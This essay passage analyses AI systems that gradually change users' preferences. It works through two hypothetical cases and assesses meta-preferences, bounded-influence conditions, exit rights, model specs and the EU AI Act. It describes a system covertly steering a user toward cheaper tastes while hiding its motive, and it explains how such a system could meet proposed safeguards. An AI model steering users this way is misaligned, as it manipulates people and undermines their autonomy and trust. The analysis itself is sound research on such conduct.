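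Many people have preferences about whether AI should influence them. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the behaviour respondents most disliked was advancing a position and trying to influence users, which 18% opposed. Some wanted AI to leave decisions to them, and others distrusted the companies, governments or religious bodies that might have biased it. Respondents qualified some other preferences with phrases such as "unless otherwise asked", so a general dislike of influence could be compatible with a request like Owen's.

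Researchers call preferences about being changed meta-preferences. A system that respected them would help Owen, who asked for the change, and would leave Ines alone unless she asked too. It would also have information that Carroll and colleagues' model lacks, since their reward functions can't represent meta-preferences.

This has the same weakness as Christman's test, since a system could change these preferences first. Developers could record her meta-preferences at the start and let her revise them only after some time away from the system. That would help if friends and other sources influenced her in the meantime, but it would do little for someone with no life outside the simulation.

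A system would also find it hard to tell from people's choices whether a new attitude was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that even repeated choices over time rarely reveal why a person's moral preferences changed. Records of the system's own inputs would be more useful.

### Standards that suit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align a system with the standards appropriate to its role instead of with the user's preferences. They think RLHF already works roughly like this, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

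They first consider having the system serve the preferences people would have with more information. This handles changes that come from learning, but not what they call genuine value change, where the new preference is no better informed than the old one. Owen might learn everything about exercise and still hate it. When he comes to love it, he hasn't corrected a mistake, so what he would prefer with more information can't determine whether the system should help him make that change.

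Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It also respects other people's values and may refuse to help someone harm others.

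A good human assistant would probably help Owen, but would ask what he hoped to get from exercise and mention the football club. This would expose the choice the system made to save money, which isn't apparent from Owen's delight at the end.

The proposal also has an advantage against a system that shapes reflection, because the standard comes from other people and changing Ines doesn't change it. The system would have to influence whoever sets the standard. That is harder, though Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture suggests a way that many systems together could do it unintentionally.

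But someone still has to apply the standard to months of small steps. A rater who saw one evening of Ines's conversations might find them kind, accurate and interesting, whichever evening it was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets values change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, choice or drift, and they cite Ammann. Their ideal therefore relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable change that they don't supply.

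### Governing the path of preferences

Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem, in which the system has to keep the development of a person's preferences within certain limits. At each time *t*, their model contains the state of the world *x*, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs *b*. The system takes an action *a* within an interaction structure *m*, which is the way it presents information and asks for input. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

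(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

In Owen's case, *x* includes his fitness, θ includes how much he likes running, and *b* includes what he thinks running does for his heart. Suggesting a route is an action, while sending the suggestion at 6 a.m. is part of the interaction structure, which the designers control. Carroll and colleagues had combined beliefs with preferences. Separating the two makes it possible to say that Owen's desire changed and not just his information. A real system would still have to infer both from what he says and does.

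The system aims to improve the person's true well-being over the whole period, though it can only estimate that well-being. Five conditions, which Kanwal and Tran also call meta-preferences, restrict how it may do so.

| Condition | What it requires | Owen | How a system that shapes reflection could meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Momentary wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over time | Improves, since he now enjoys what he wished he enjoyed | Remove the wish to be fit |
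| Reflective endorsement | Judged by their final preferences, the person has few regrets | Met | Produce final preferences that approve |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay near the path they would have taken under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline | Spend the permitted change on wants that are cheap to satisfy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow, on average | Met if the system tells him the truth | Use true but carefully selected experiences |
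| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Met if he can try other sports | Make the person's wants simple and easy to predict |

Owen's case shows why coherence is a weak safeguard. At first he loved the sofa but wished to be active, and a system could resolve that conflict by changing either preference. Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as the final-reward objective, because the system may have produced the preferences a person judges by. That leaves bounded influence as the main protection, since it compares the person with how they would have developed on a path the system did not choose.

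The condition measures influence at time *t* as the distance between the person's average expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*. Suppose Owen's liking for exercise would have stayed at 20 out of 100, and the system raises it by a point a week for 40 weeks. If it then stays at 60 until the end of the second year, the weekly distances add up to 3,380. If it instead returned to 20 right after week 40, they would add up to 820. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a temporary one of the same size, even if the person welcomes it.

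Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of one point, Owen could never get more than a point away from 20, however slowly he changed. A speed limit would cap how much the distance grows each week. At one point a week, Owen could reach 60 in 40 weeks, but a system could also gradually move Ines just as far from the cello.

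The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. If a policy had an even chance of raising Owen's liking to 40 or lowering it to 0, the average would still be 20, and the formula would show no influence. Developers could fix this by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

What the condition allows depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention, all of Owen's change counts against the system. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor, and a human trainer seems a sensible baseline for Owen. The condition would then allow the system to change him about as much as a good trainer would. Comparing a system with a human in the same role is probably the most useful idea in the proposal, although no human profession is an obvious comparison for a system that generates most of someone's life.

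The five conditions are a sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the limits, measures and baselines, and don't claim that these are the only correct conditions. They also argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, from none for a calculator to extensive ones for a constant companion.

### The power to refuse, leave and revise

Ruan would judge a change by what people can still do. Besides getting an outcome they seem to want, they should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, remain able to revise their ends, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. Ruan also sets minimum levels that other benefits can't offset, so a very enjoyable simulation would not make up for someone losing the ability to leave it.

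Owen would find it hard to give up running, but that alone isn't a fault, since people find it hard to give up anything they love. It matters whether the difficulty comes from the activity, because he would miss running, or from the system's design, because cancelling would also delete every companion he runs with. Ruan warns about platforms that make leaving psychologically difficult. One practical check would be whether Owen can still enjoy exercise in an ordinary park with the system switched off.

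A system that shapes reflection could leave all these powers intact while ensuring that nobody wanted to use them. Looking at many users might reveal this. People ordinarily drop hobbies because they move house, get injured or find something better. If almost none of a system's million users ever changed course, that would be a reason to suspect that they couldn't revise their ends in practice, though not proof, since they might just be very happy.

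### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a reorganisation of the company's public guidance for its models around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

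Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies to Owen's case. A model may point out to a user that a choice which seems harder now "better serves their deeper commitments", and may help the user reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. So on a cold morning the model could remind Owen why he wanted to run, but it couldn't overrule him if he stayed in bed.

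This guidance covers a model that acts on a guess about what someone really wants, but it fits slow, welcome change less well. After two years, a prediction that Ines would choose birds on reflection would be correct, and she would make the choice herself. The definition of agency would count against the system only if her ability to understand and choose had weakened. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises an earlier version, which told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". That phrase describes what went wrong for Ines more directly, since the system's agenda was to save resources.

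Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

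The disclosure test separates the two cases well. Owen's system could tell him everything, including that running was cheaper to supply than football, and any reluctance to mention that would be a warning sign. Ines's system had a motive it would have had to hide, at least in the early months. The test applies to slow changes as well as sudden ones, and a user's later approval doesn't excuse failing it. But it relies on the model's judgement of its own conduct, and a model may not detect that training has rewarded it for shifting people's tastes.

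Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

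The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention that virtual reality gives a system more control over what people perceive. They also say that people may be unable to resist a technique even when they know about it, so disclosing it wouldn't automatically make a system lawful. The ban still almost certainly wouldn't apply to Owen, who asked for the change, understood it and became healthier.

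Ines would have a stronger complaint, but still a difficult one. Article 5 concerns decisions, and no single decision turned her from music to birds. Her lawyers could argue that the system's selection of films and companions was purposefully manipulative and led her to give up the cello. They would then have to show that this caused her significant harm, even though she says she has never been happier.
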